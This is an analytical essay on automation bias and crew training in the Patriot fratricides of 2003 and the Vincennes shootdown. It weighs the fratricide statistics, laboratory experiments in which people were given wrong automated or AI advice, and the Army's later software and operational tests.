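The chain begins with what the team called "undisciplined automation": designers automate functions, and users adopt them, without due regard for the effect on operators. The designers automate whatever they can and leave the remaining tasks to the operator. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes two ways these tasks can become unreasonable. First, they may demand too much or too little of the operator. Even motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Second, the tasks may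 be so disconnected that the operator cannot form a working idea of what the machine is doing, and so cannot intervene sensibly when it goes wrong.

Hawley found that Patriot's designers and testers had paid little explicit attention to which tasks the automation left to soldiers. They also had not worked out whether soldiers could reasonably perform those tasks, how to train them to do so, or how this division of work affected the combined reliability of crew and machine.

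The team also reproduced the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, it gives the operator a limited time to veto and then acts. Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes correspond roughly to these two levels. If an operator is too distracted, confused or slow to respond in time, a missile launches at level six but not at level five.

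*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes the operator's position as a catch-22. Designers bring in automation because they think it does the job better than people, then leave a person to notice when it is wrong.

That position is harder still if nobody tells the operator where the machine tends to fail. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully cure the problem, and the information did not find its way into training, tactics or units' standing procedures. Developers kept looking for technical cures, including more artificial intelligence. In the meantime they assumed that operators would make up for the classification errors, and no test had checked whether operators could. (Hawley hedges slightly on who knew: users either did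 not hear about the problem or heard and did little.)

The 1991 Gulf War then gave the branch a reason not to worry, because crews had used automatic mode against Scuds with what Hawley calls a "seeming success". Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* states that the 1991 version of Patriot had little success against Scuds. If so, the Army's confidence rested partly on intercepts that never took place. Hawley also mentions anecdotal reports of near-fratricides in automatic mode during that war, caused by the same classification and identification problems, but the reports led to no change.

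According to a description quoted in Hawley's 2007 account, Patriot's organizational culture came to emphasize "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The British board had described American training in almost the same words, so the two descriptions probably share a source. After 1991 the Army also used less experienced operating crews and gave them less training.

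That training consisted largely of drills. The Army taught crews to fight an air battle much the way it taught them to set up their equipment, by mastering routines. Hawley and colleagues sorted the knowledge a crew needs into three kinds: facts and rules, tactical judgment, and the procedures for carrying out a decision. Classroom lessons covered the facts, and simulators covered the buttons and switches. Tactical judgment, which meant working out what to do in a particular situation, received little attention, so crews learned to respond to X with Y out of habit. Units then tested their crews on the same drills, so a crew that passed had good reason to believe it was ready for combat.

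The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the battery's control station and the battalion's command post, the two places where the decision to fire was made or passed on. The 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, which was responsible for protecting US ground forces from air and missile attack, gave some support to this criticism in its own history of the war. According to the Arms Control Association, it recommended that the Army consider putting more senior officers in charge of batteries. It was concerned about the FROG-7, a short-range Iraqi missile that a battery had to detect and engage within about 90 seconds. The command's chief of staff also praised Patriot, writing that doubts about the system's lethality "should be forever silenced".

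The chain ends with automation bias, the crews' over-reliance on the system's output. Hawley thinks the branch had gradually created the conditions for it before anyone fired a missile in Iraq. Over 25 years, the Army kept adding automation to cope with new threats, and the operator's job changed from controlling the system to supervising it. But the Army went on selecting, training and assessing crews much as before.

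The Army had employed human-factors specialists to notice such problems, and after the project had begun, the officer who managed Patriot's requirements asked how 20 years of their work on the system had missed so much. Hawley's team went back through the assessments and test reports from the mid-1980s on. The early ones dealt mainly with controls, display symbols and users' opinions, and the methods hardly changed as Patriot did. Signs of the later problems had begun to appear in test results, but people dismissed them as isolated training issues to fix later, and mostly never fixed them. The team found no mention of the Vincennes in any of these documents, although human-factors researchers had discussed that shootdown widely and Patriot had much in common with Aegis.

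### Why the laboratory asked for expertise

The team told Vane that the Army should rethink the operators' role so that soldiers, not the system, made the final decision to fire. The team also recommended developing more expert crews.

Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that the team chose the word "expertise" over "training". By expertise he meant the ability to think critically about an unfamiliar situation, using a large store of technical and tactical knowledge. Developing it takes several years, with practice on difficult cases, feedback, experience on the job and guidance from experts. A longer course of the same drills would not produce it. The Army's personnel system moved people on before they had those years.

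The first recommendation depended on the second. Hawley and colleagues defined "positive human control" as using conscious problem-solving to decide whether to shoot, rather than going along with the system's recommendation. A soldier who always follows the computer's recommendation to fire meets the formal requirement for a human decision but adds almost nothing to that decision. Hawley therefore regards an automated system with a poorly trained crew as, in effect, fully automated, whatever mode it is in.

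By 2017 he had become less confident in his own remedy. He was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for such a job, and he thought it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He still accepted a high level of automation against large missile raids.

### Two in eleven, or one in 20,500

Hawley reports that the fratricide rate prompted Vane's request. American Patriot units made eleven engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two, or 18 percent, against friendly aircraft. In its summary, the Defense Science Board instead stresses the 41,000 sorties. On that basis the rate is one shootdown in 20,500 sorties, or about 0.005 percent, which is also correct but makes the problem look much smaller.

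| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| When a US Patriot unit fired, how often was the target friendly? | 2 ÷ 11 | 18 percent |
| How often did a coalition sortie end in a Patriot shootdown? | 2 ÷ 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |

A commander deciding how far to trust Patriot's firing decisions needs the first figure. A pilot wondering about the risk of tonight's flight needs something like the second. They differ so much because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. Let *N* be the number of friendly sorties, *e* the chance that Patriot shoots down the aircraft on any one of them, and *M* the number of enemy missiles it engages. The friendly share of all engagements is then roughly

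*Ne* ÷ (*Ne* + *M*).

With *N* = 41,000, *e* = 1/20,500 and *M* = 9, this gives 2 ÷ (2 + 9), the same 18 percent. A system can therefore classify nearly every aircraft it detects correctly and still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it fires. To bring that share down from 18 percent to 1 percent with the same flights and missiles, *e* would have to fall to about one in 450,000, a 22-fold improvement.

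The formula also shows a weakness in the 18 percent figure, which depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy launches. If Iraq had launched ten times as many missiles into the defended areas and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two shootdowns would have made up 2 of 92 engagements, or about 2 percent, but Patriot would have been no safer for pilots. Anyone who compares the rate across wars, or before and after a software change, has to allow for this.

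Two events are also too few to estimate either rate precisely. If each engagement were an independent trial with the same risk, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 18 percent would run from about 2 to 52 percent. A similar calculation for sorties gives a range from one in 170,000 to one in 5,700. These ranges are rough because commanders changed how they used the launchers after the first shootdown, so the engagements were not independent.

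The number of sorties is an imperfect measure of exposure to Patriot because it gives every flight equal weight. Some aircraft never came near a battery, while others crossed the coverage of several on the way out and again on the way home. The risk also depended on whether the aircraft had a working transponder, whether it was descending toward a base, and whether the battery below could communicate with its headquarters.

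The F/A-18 was lost about two weeks into the 30 days, and the Air Force then restricted Patriot's authority to fire. If the flights were spread evenly and the restriction took effect immediately, only about 19,000 sorties faced the full risk, and their rate was closer to one in 10,000.

The task force used a different measure, writing that possible observations of friendly aircraft by Patriot units numbered "in the millions". It did not show its arithmetic, but 41,000 sorties multiplied by 60 batteries is 2.46 million pairs. Two shootdowns in that many pairs is about one in 1.2 million. (The U.S. Army counted 54 batteries and the task force up to 62, which makes little difference here.) This rate probably understates the risk to friendly aircraft, because the batteries stood in eight countries, according to the Army, and no aircraft flew past all of them. A better denominator would be the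 number of times a friendly aircraft passed through a battery's coverage while the battery was free to fire, but neither the Army nor the task force published that number.

Each review uses a number that suits its argument. The task force points to millions of observations, among which "even very-low-probability failures" could produce a fratricide, and this makes IFF and other protections for every flight look urgent. The other review's figure, two wrong targets out of eleven, draws attention to the decision to fire and the people who make it.

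### Fixing the information or the crew

*Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a military information paper, had already named training and interoperability, the ability of different systems to work together, as possible contributing factors in the friendly-fire incidents. The task force and the laboratory each gave more weight to one of the two.

Their sources partly explain this. The task force spent its February 2004 meeting on IFF, with speakers from the National Security Agency and the Navy's aviation specialists, and several other sessions dealt with building a single air picture. Training appears in only one of its briefing titles, in connection with Patriot's successor. Hawley's team, by contrast, studied human performance professionally and was answering a general who already suspected a vigilance problem.

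The two reviews' agreement on human control is weaker evidence because they were not fully independent. Both drew on the official inquiries, and the office that managed Patriot's requirements briefed the task force on friendly fire and later asked the laboratory to extend its project. The task force did not get the idea from Hawley's report, however, because it ended its work in June 2004, months before the laboratory briefed Vane.

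A working Mode 4 reply would probably have saved the Tornado, as the British board concluded. It would have helped less in the F/A-18 shootdown, because Patriot was reporting a ballistic missile.

The battery that shot down the Tornado was isolated and would have benefited from a network that gave it a wider picture. But a network can also spread a mistake and make it look confirmed. On the night the F/A-18 was shot down, two batteries and a command post were in contact, and each report of a missile made the others more confident. More connections would have helped only if they had brought in independent information, such as an AWACS track of a friendly fighter in the same place.

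Expertise might have helped in both cases, because a skilled operator with enough time can check whether a track is behaving like a missile. The British board found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire on the Tornado, but in 2007 Hawley put it at less than ten seconds. He did not say when his count began. The difference matters a great deal to his recommendation, because a trained person can query the system and look at a track's speed and altitude in a minute, but in ten seconds even an expert would mostly have to accept what the display showed. If the shorter figure is right, the task force's approach of getting better information to the crew before an engagement starts looks more useful for that night than a more expert crew.

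The remedies complement each other, since an expert can't reason about an aircraft that the battery's display shows only as a missile, and a novice may not know how to use a better display. But a service with a limited budget has to choose which change to make first, and neither review included an estimate of how many shootdowns each would prevent.

### What looking back cannot prove

The task force admitted that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". Hawley goes further, tracing the two shootdowns to a chain of conditions, several of which are well documented. The Army's board of inquiry criticized the drills, for example, and earlier tests had revealed the classification errors. It is much harder to show that these conditions caused the shootdowns, or that changing them would have prevented either one.

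The project set out to explain failures, but the crews in the nine engagements of real missiles worked under the same doctrine and culture of trust, and their trust was justified. Because the doctrine and culture were common to all eleven engagements, they can't by themselves explain why two went wrong. They can explain why the crews failed to stop an error that had started elsewhere, with a silent transponder or a false track, which is roughly what Hawley claims. To test even that claim, a researcher would need to show the same false track to crews with different training and count how many fired.

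The war allows only a limited version of this comparison. If Riggs's sources are right, officers in two batteries held their fire against false missiles on 2 and 3 April. They shared an Army culture with the crews who fired, but as far as anyone can tell, they differed in that one battery had extra time and the other had a fresh reason to distrust the system. That fits Hawley's view that trust mattered, but it also suggests that a crew's habits could change overnight, without years of expertise.

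Hawley defines "automation bias" as unwarranted over-reliance, so calling the crews biased means judging that their reliance was unwarranted given what they could see at the time. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado saw a missile symbol, got no IFF reply and followed its rules. A careful person with the same display and instructions might have done the same. The outcome alone is not enough to tell whether a decision was biased or was reasonable but based on bad information. An experimenter can tell by controlling what the operator can see.

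The chain also depends on what kind of technical error started each event. Known classification faults explain the Tornado shootdown well, but they explain the F/A-18 shootdown less well if electromagnetic interference was to blame. The 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command took that possibility seriously enough to recommend a study of the problem and new tactics. If interference was the cause, warning crews about misclassification would have prepared them for a different fault, although better judgment might still have helped them doubt what they saw.

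Hawley has a good answer to the charge of hindsight, because he had warned the Army in advance. In 1992 he wrote a working paper arguing that the Army was heading for trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode, but he failed to persuade the system's developers. After the 2003 war he gave the paper to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A few days later, one of the investigation's technical specialists told him it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. The original was never published, and the laboratory issued a later version under three names only in 2005, after the shootdowns, so readers cannot easily check how specific the warning was. There is no reason to doubt that he was working on the problem, however, because the Army published his work on it in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994), nine years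 before the invasion.

A warning given in advance deserves more weight than an explanation given afterward. But Hawley says his field can predict what kinds of errors will occur and is very weak at predicting how many there will be or when. A forecast without those details is hard to disprove, and it does not support the claim that the shootdowns were almost inevitable. In 1991, Patriot crews used the same automatic mode in combat without shooting down a friendly aircraft.

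## Laboratory research on crews, stress and automated advice

On 6 October 1988, three months after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, five psychologists representing the American Psychological Association testified about it before a panel of the House Armed Services Committee. They wanted more money for research on decisions under stress. Congress provided it, and for about nine years Navy researchers put officers through simulated air battles. Meanwhile, psychologists interested in cockpit automation planted errors in computer advice to see whether people would catch them. The two groups' experiments tested several of the explanations that investigators had offered for the shootdowns, though neither group reproduced the events of 1988 or 2003.

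### The testimony to Congress

Squires (1988), in *Peril for Pilots*, reported what three of the psychologists said. Richard Pew, who managed an experimental psychology department at a technology company, said crews could come to give a computer's recommendation more authority than it deserved. Robert Helmreich of the University of Texas described two airline crashes in which the crews complained that working systems were "screwed up" but did not check them. He thought that with more training under stress, the Vincennes crew "might have stopped and examined the links in the chain". Richard Nisbett of the University of Michigan told the panel that people under stress may treat other people's judgments as fact.

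Nisbett's remark fits the Vincennes best. The officer who coordinated air defense trusted one or two petty officers who said the aircraft was descending, and he told the captain so. He did not look at the console in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing.

Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, criticized the psychologists' testimony to Congress because they had based it on reading the Navy's investigation and its endorsements. The investigators had written that stress and an unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role", but the psychologists testified that failings of judgment under stress "clearly contributed". A Navy psychiatrist and psychologist who had spent three days with the crew thought it "highly implausible" that five or more experienced people would all misperceive the same data. Roberts took that quotation from a book by the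 ship's captain, who had an obvious interest in another explanation. Even so, nobody had firmly established that stress was a cause, and Congress was paying for research into it.

### The Navy's simulated air battles

The Office of Naval Research sponsored the program, called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes how experienced officers performed with the Navy's existing displays in simulated peacekeeping missions near a coast. The officers mixed up track numbers, recalling 7003 as 7033. They remembered climbing aircraft as descending and attributed one track's actions to another. Some kept their first assessment of a threat for the whole scenario, regardless of new information.

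These errors closely resemble those on the Vincennes, though these officers were not in combat. Time pressure and an overloaded memory may therefore be enough to produce them, without the fear of being attacked. The results also weaken the Navy psychiatrist and psychologist's objection a little, because they show that experienced people do confuse climbing with descending, but they don't show five people doing it at once. The researchers started from the Vincennes, so they were presumably looking for errors of this kind.

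The team then built a prototype display for the captain and the tactical action officer. Earlier analysis had suggested that officers mostly assess situations by matching them to ones they had seen before, so the designers tried to make patterns visible. The display plotted each track's altitude and range over time, used an arrow to show whether it was climbing or descending, and listed the evidence for and against the current assessment. The designers deliberately left the decisions to the officers.

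Eight expert teams tested an early version of the display. Each team ran four scenarios, two with the existing displays alone and two with the prototype added, and the researchers varied the order. With the prototype, the teams sent fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. All three differences were statistically significant. The researchers could not tell which parts of the display had helped. None of these results measures how often a team wrongly engaged a neutral aircraft, so they don't show whether the display would make a crew less likely to shoot at an airliner.

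The last TADMUS experiment combined the display with training. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) set out the plan. The participants were experienced officers at the Navy's Surface Warfare Officers School, working in teams of six through four half-hour scenarios set in the Persian Gulf. Eight teams would use the standard simulator. Another eight would also get the decision display and about five and a half hours of training, which included a computer course on decision-making, a short teamwork workshop and practice scenarios that the team reviewed afterward.

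All the training methods from Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) together would have taken about twelve and a half hours. To save time, the researchers gave priority to decision-making and teamwork over stress management, which makes sense if memory and communication cause most of the errors.

The second group received both the display and the training, so a better score would not show which of them had worked. Five other teams had used the display without the training in 1998, but mainly to refine the procedure. Raters had also struggled to agree on how well teams performed, so the researchers revised the scoring. Only four teams had finished when Johnston and colleagues wrote their paper, so it contains hypotheses but no results.

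### Planting a machine error

TADMUS gave officers better data but did not test whether they would follow a machine's wrong advice, as Hawley's diagnosis of automation bias in Patriot crews implies they would. Testing that requires a computer aid that gives advice but is set up to fail at times, with accurate information elsewhere on the screen. Participants can then make errors of omission, missing a problem because the aid failed to report it, or errors of commission, following a wrong instruction either without checking the other information or despite it.

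Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best-known experiment of this type in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes it in detail. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft's symbol on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. When the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone, they had to press the correct button. A gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds.

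Each student faced 100 such events. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but said that the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 (94 percent) | 71.85 (82 percent) |
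| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 (41 percent) | 0.18 (3 percent) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65 percent) | No instructions given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

(The NASA report also puts the aided group's accuracy on the six silent events at 65 percent. The average of 2.44 misses implies 59 percent, and only that figure makes the group's total add up.)

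Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of the aided students followed every one. They did so even though the aided students, on average, underrated the aid, thinking it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. Students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid gave bad instructions tended to follow fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44.

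Aviation Today (2000) thought the experiment should set off alarm bells about cockpit design. But the aided students did better overall. The aid gained them about 11 correct responses on ordinary events and cost them about two on the silent events and four on the wrong instructions, a net gain of five. If every error costs the same, the aid is worth having. On these figures, it becomes harmful once following a bad instruction costs more than about 2.3 times as much as any other error:

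(11.18 − 2.26) ÷ 3.92 ≈ 2.3.

A bad instruction to fire can kill a friendly crew. That error and failing to fire at a real missile are both far worse than misreading or missing a gauge, so the same calculation for an air-defense battery could come out either way, depending on how often the system is wrong and how many real missiles the crew would miss without it.

### Adding a person, adding a reminder

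Skitka reports a second experiment that tried several remedies. It compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which one student flew and the other helped to monitor while doing multiplication problems. The aid again failed silently six times and gave six wrong instructions. Neither having a second crew member nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made a significant difference to either kind of error.

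Telling students that they *must* check the aid didn't help significantly either. They followed 3.31 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for students told only that they could check. Explaining the two kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced the average to 2.59, about a third lower than with the ordinary training, but had no effect on errors of omission.

The result for pairs is perhaps the most troubling for Patriot, because two batteries and a command post all accepted the same false missile as real on the night of the F/A-18 shootdown. Having more people watch, or requiring them to check, does not guarantee that anyone will check.

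Students in a laboratory may not care much about how they perform, but Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which have computer screens in place of most dials. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. However, the researchers found this pattern only afterward, and those pilots may have been more careful to begin with.

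The pilots also tended to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. The Vincennes sailors who described a descent that the ship's tapes did not record may have done the same. If so, their sincerity and experience did little to prevent the error, and investigators should be wary of using operators' memories to reconstruct what a display showed.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

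Later experiments came closer to the military task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using a few features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which the features were partly or completely hidden and they had ten or seven seconds to answer.

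After most answers, a "team member" gave a recommendation, and respondents could change their answer. The experimenters varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether it was right. Respondents switched 23 percent of the time. Among those advised by the AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

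Switching answers does not by itself show bias, because a person who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. Respondents also got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing. Someone who knows they are guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser described as thoroughly tested.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 respondents from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the AI's advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those with correct advice, and the survey respondents did so in 9.0 percent. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the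 estimates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the survey respondents, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

Military education may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest. But the cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right against the public's 52 percent. Adjusting for practice scores makes skill a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets also took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, so those who did may have been unusually interested.

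The West Point study also measured distrust in the form of "algorithm aversion", the rejection of good advice from a machine. It reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 44 or 45 percent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That comparison may be misleading, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, 1,180 in all, and received AI advice in about 44 percent of rounds. That makes roughly 519 trials with advice, almost exactly the 516 in the analysis. If trials with agreement were included, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The reported rejection rate would then mostly measure how often people kept right answers, and would be weak evidence of distrust.

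### From the laboratory to a crew under fire

None of these experiments showed a false missile track to a trained air-defense crew. The TADMUS officers were the participants most like real crews, but they were not testing a machine that told them to fire. The participants who received wrong advice were students, pilots, cadets and members of the public.

The time limits are fairly realistic. A student had ten seconds to respond to a gauge, which is within the range of estimates of how long the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had. The stakes are harder to reproduce. Participants who lose nothing by being wrong may check less than a soldier would, which would exaggerate the bias. But fear could narrow a soldier's attention and make checking less likely.

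Danger also changes what counts as a reasonable decision. Suppose a crew wants only to minimize deaths and its interceptor always works. If the track is an aircraft, firing kills *A* people, and if it is a missile, holding fire kills *S* soldiers. The crew should fire when the probability of a missile is greater than

*A* ÷ (*A* + *S*).

If the aircraft carries one pilot and 20 soldiers are at the predicted impact point, the threshold is about 5 percent, so a crew could think a warning was probably false and still be right to fire. In the student experiment, by contrast, following an instruction that the gauges contradicted was always a mistake. A high rate of firing on doubtful warnings therefore does not by itself show that a crew is biased.

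The 1988 shootdown fits the research on memory and teamwork much better than the research on automation bias. Aegis did not recommend firing at Flight 655, and it correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. As Admiral Crowe pointed out, Aegis could not determine an aircraft's type, so it had not identified Flight 655 as a civilian airliner. The Navy's investigation doesn't support Kahn and colleagues, who cite the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion in which the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis.

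Roberts describes an alternative to the faulty-memory explanation, from a 1992 thesis by Kristen Dotterway, an Air Force captain. Dotterway argued that the system had swapped the airliner's track number with that of a descending Navy A-6. If so, the sailors accurately reported a descent but attributed it to the wrong aircraft. The TADMUS finding about confused track numbers would then be more relevant than the one about confused altitudes, and a display that kept each track's history visible might still have helped.

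The Tornado shootdown is closer to an error of commission, because the computer reported an anti-radiation missile and the crew acted on it. But the students had gauges that they knew were always right, while the Patriot crew got no transponder reply from the aircraft and had a poor link to its headquarters. The 65 percent rate can't be applied to a crew with so little to check the computer against. The finding that people become more skeptical of a machine after experiencing its errors does apply. It may explain why Echo Battery held its fire the day after it shot down the F/A-18, if Riggs's sources are right.

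None of the three shootdowns in 1988 and 2003 was an error of omission, in which a crew fails to act on something the system has missed. The survey findings about general knowledge of AI don't apply well either, because the crews had trained on one particular system and the relevant knowledge was where that system tended to fail.

The F/A-18 shootdown differed from the experiments with planted advice, in which a person always received a recommendation and then chose whether to act on it. According to Hawley, the tactical director ordered launchers to "ready" without realizing that the system would fire by itself. An experiment on that error would have to test whether operators know which mode their system is in and how it will respond to their next order.

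## What the Navy and Army changed, and how the changes tested

Before a service fields new equipment or software, an ordinary unit usually tries it in an operational test, which combines simulated battles with live firings. These tests resemble the conditions of the shootdowns more closely than the laboratory experiments did, because trained soldiers work the real consoles. The Army tested Patriot's revised software this way in 2006 and early 2007, and Hawley's team watched the crews. The Navy's changes began much earlier, with a press briefing in August 1988.

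### The Navy's promises

Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci, who gave that briefing with Admiral Crowe, said the investigation of the Vincennes would lead to several changes. The Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* named two. The Navy would modify the displays that gave Aegis crews critical information about approaching targets, and it would give the operators psychological tests to make sure they were ready for combat.

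The promise about displays addressed a known weakness, the lack of real-time altitude on the Vincennes's large screens. The TADMUS display later addressed the same problem, but only as a prototype in a simulator. Neither the prototype nor Carlucci's announcement shows what the Navy installed on its cruisers, or when.

The same caution applies to the psychological tests, and the TADMUS research suggests they are a weak remedy. Officers in that research made the same kind of mistake as the Vincennes crew even though nobody was shooting at them, so screening out the sailors most likely to panic would still have left many of those errors.

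TADMUS also produced training courses, but their existence does not show that Aegis crews routinely took them.

Neither of the changes the newspaper named would have helped a crew recognize an airliner, and that may have been the bigger problem. Crowe told reporters that even without the mistaken report of a military IFF signal, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile". He also said that the report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before Captain Rogers fired, when Rogers already had permission to fire. If Crowe was right, a better altitude display would have corrected a late error, but the captain would still have faced an unidentified aircraft coming toward him. A quick way to match it to a scheduled flight would have been more useful. Still, Rogers had let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark without firing, so he may have been open to persuasion, and a clear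 sign that it was climbing might have influenced him.

### The Army's first fixes

In December 2004, the U.S. Army said that lessons from Iraq had already improved Patriot's performance. It had added a satellite radio to the battalion command post that links the batteries, and it had improved the software that identifies, classifies and correlates objects in the air. (Correlating tracks means working out which reports from different sensors describe the same object.)

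The radio gave the battalion a voice and data link to the higher headquarters that identified aircraft and authorized engagements. On the night the F/A-18 was lost, such a link might have let the battalion reach someone who knew where the Navy's aircraft were. It would have been less help to the Tornado, because the battery that fired on it had trouble reaching its own battalion. The Army's announcement included no test results for either change.

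A larger package followed, called Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6). A post-deployment build is a numbered software release for Patriot units already in service. Raytheon described PDB-6 as a mix of improvements users had requested, improvements it had already planned, and lessons from the Iraq war. Hawley wrote that PDB-6 was meant to correct many of the faults generally blamed for the fratricides.

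Early firings had mixed results. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) reports every year on the services' tests. Its report for fiscal year 2005, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, described a test that November in which a battery with PDB-6 software tracked and engaged a ballistic missile, but the interceptor missed. In another test, Raytheon programmed the first shot to miss so that the operators had to engage the target again, and said that Patriot met every objective. Both tests measured whether Patriot could hit a missile, but not whether a crew would avoid firing on a friendly aircraft.

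### A combat information center on land

The Army also expanded the PDB-6 test to try a different way of deciding when to fire. It added a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion command post, similar in concept to the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. If the idea worked, this center would give the order to fire instead of the usual combination of a battery's control station and the battalion's coordination post. According to Hawley, the Army was implicitly recognizing that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement alone.

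The center had to give its crew a fuller picture of the airspace, so that they would make more accurate decisions, and do so quickly enough for them to respond to ballistic missiles. These goals conflict because adding people and information usually takes more time.

The Aegis model had also failed aboard the Vincennes, and the order that led to the F/A-18 launch had come from a battalion command post. Moving the decision up to the battalion would therefore help only if the people there had better information than their predecessors in 2003 and knew how the launchers would respond to their orders.

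### Training the test crews

The unit that would take the test trained from the fall of 2005 to the summer of 2006. The Army had asked Hawley's team to evaluate human performance in the test, and the team became alarmed during the training. The soldiers were completing the scheduled events, but individuals and crews weren't reaching the required level of performance.

The team saw several faults that it had described in its earlier reports on training. The program spent too little time on fighting an air battle, which was the unit's main task in the test. It also set its standards too low, used unsuitable methods, and gave crews poor feedback after exercises. The instructors were in effect teaching the new software with the same approach that the Army's board had criticized after the shootdowns.

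This threatened the test itself as well as the crews' performance, because when a poorly trained crew shoots down a simulated friendly aircraft, an evaluator can't tell whether the crew, the software or the new command arrangement was at fault. Hawley called this kind of exercise a "hollow test", a term he took from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Such a test meets the requirement to hold one but teaches little about the system. Hawley often saw planners change or script events to work around the weaknesses of struggling crews.

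### The PDB-6 test

The test had several parts, which DOT&E set out in *PATRIOT / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, its report for fiscal year 2006:

1. In August and September 2006, crews at Fort Bliss used real Patriot equipment while a simulator supplied the targets.
2. In September, testers in Colorado examined how Patriot exchanged information with other systems.
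3. In October and November, crews fired at two ballistic missiles and a cruise missile, and hit all three.
4. In November, a unit operated its equipment in the field for a sustained period near Fort Bliss.

The Army added further simulator runs in January and February 2007.

The Army had only one simulator of the necessary kind, so it could test only one battery at a time. This was a serious gap because the error that led to the F/A-18 shootdown had developed between connected units. DOT&E also asked the Army to upgrade its simulators to model IFF, so the simulated battles apparently did not realistically show crews a friendly aircraft with a silent transponder, the problem that contributed to the loss of the Tornado.

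The classification error in the Tornado case was also hard to examine. The Army had not yet fired a Patriot at a realistic anti-radiation missile. It had found a suitable target through the Navy, but the target went to a higher-priority program. Such a firing would mainly have tested Patriot's ability to defend itself, though it might also have provided data to help distinguish these missiles from aircraft.

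Even with these gaps, crews committed fratricides in the test. Hawley wrote that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent". The conditions included lost network connections, dropped tracks and wrongly correlated tracks. An aircraft's identity is attached to its track, so if the system loses a friendly aircraft and then opens a new track for it, or attaches a report to the wrong object, the crew may no longer see that the aircraft is friendly.

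Hawley did not publish the number of fratricides or the number of friendly aircraft that the crews faced. Without those figures, nobody can compare the test with the war. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one fratricide at the wartime rate of one in 20,500 sorties, testers would need roughly

20,500 × ln 20 ≈ 61,000

friendly flights. A test of one battery at a time is unlikely to have included nearly so many. If fratricides were frequent, then either the testers had packed the scenarios with difficult cases, which is what a good test should do, or the crews were performing much worse than those in Iraq. Possibly both were true.

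The fratricides also don't prove that the software fixes had failed. To find out, the Army would have had to run equally trained crews through the same scenarios, some with the old software and some with the new. Hawley's complaint about poor training makes the test harder to interpret, whether as his evidence against PDB-6 or as evidence that the fixes had worked.

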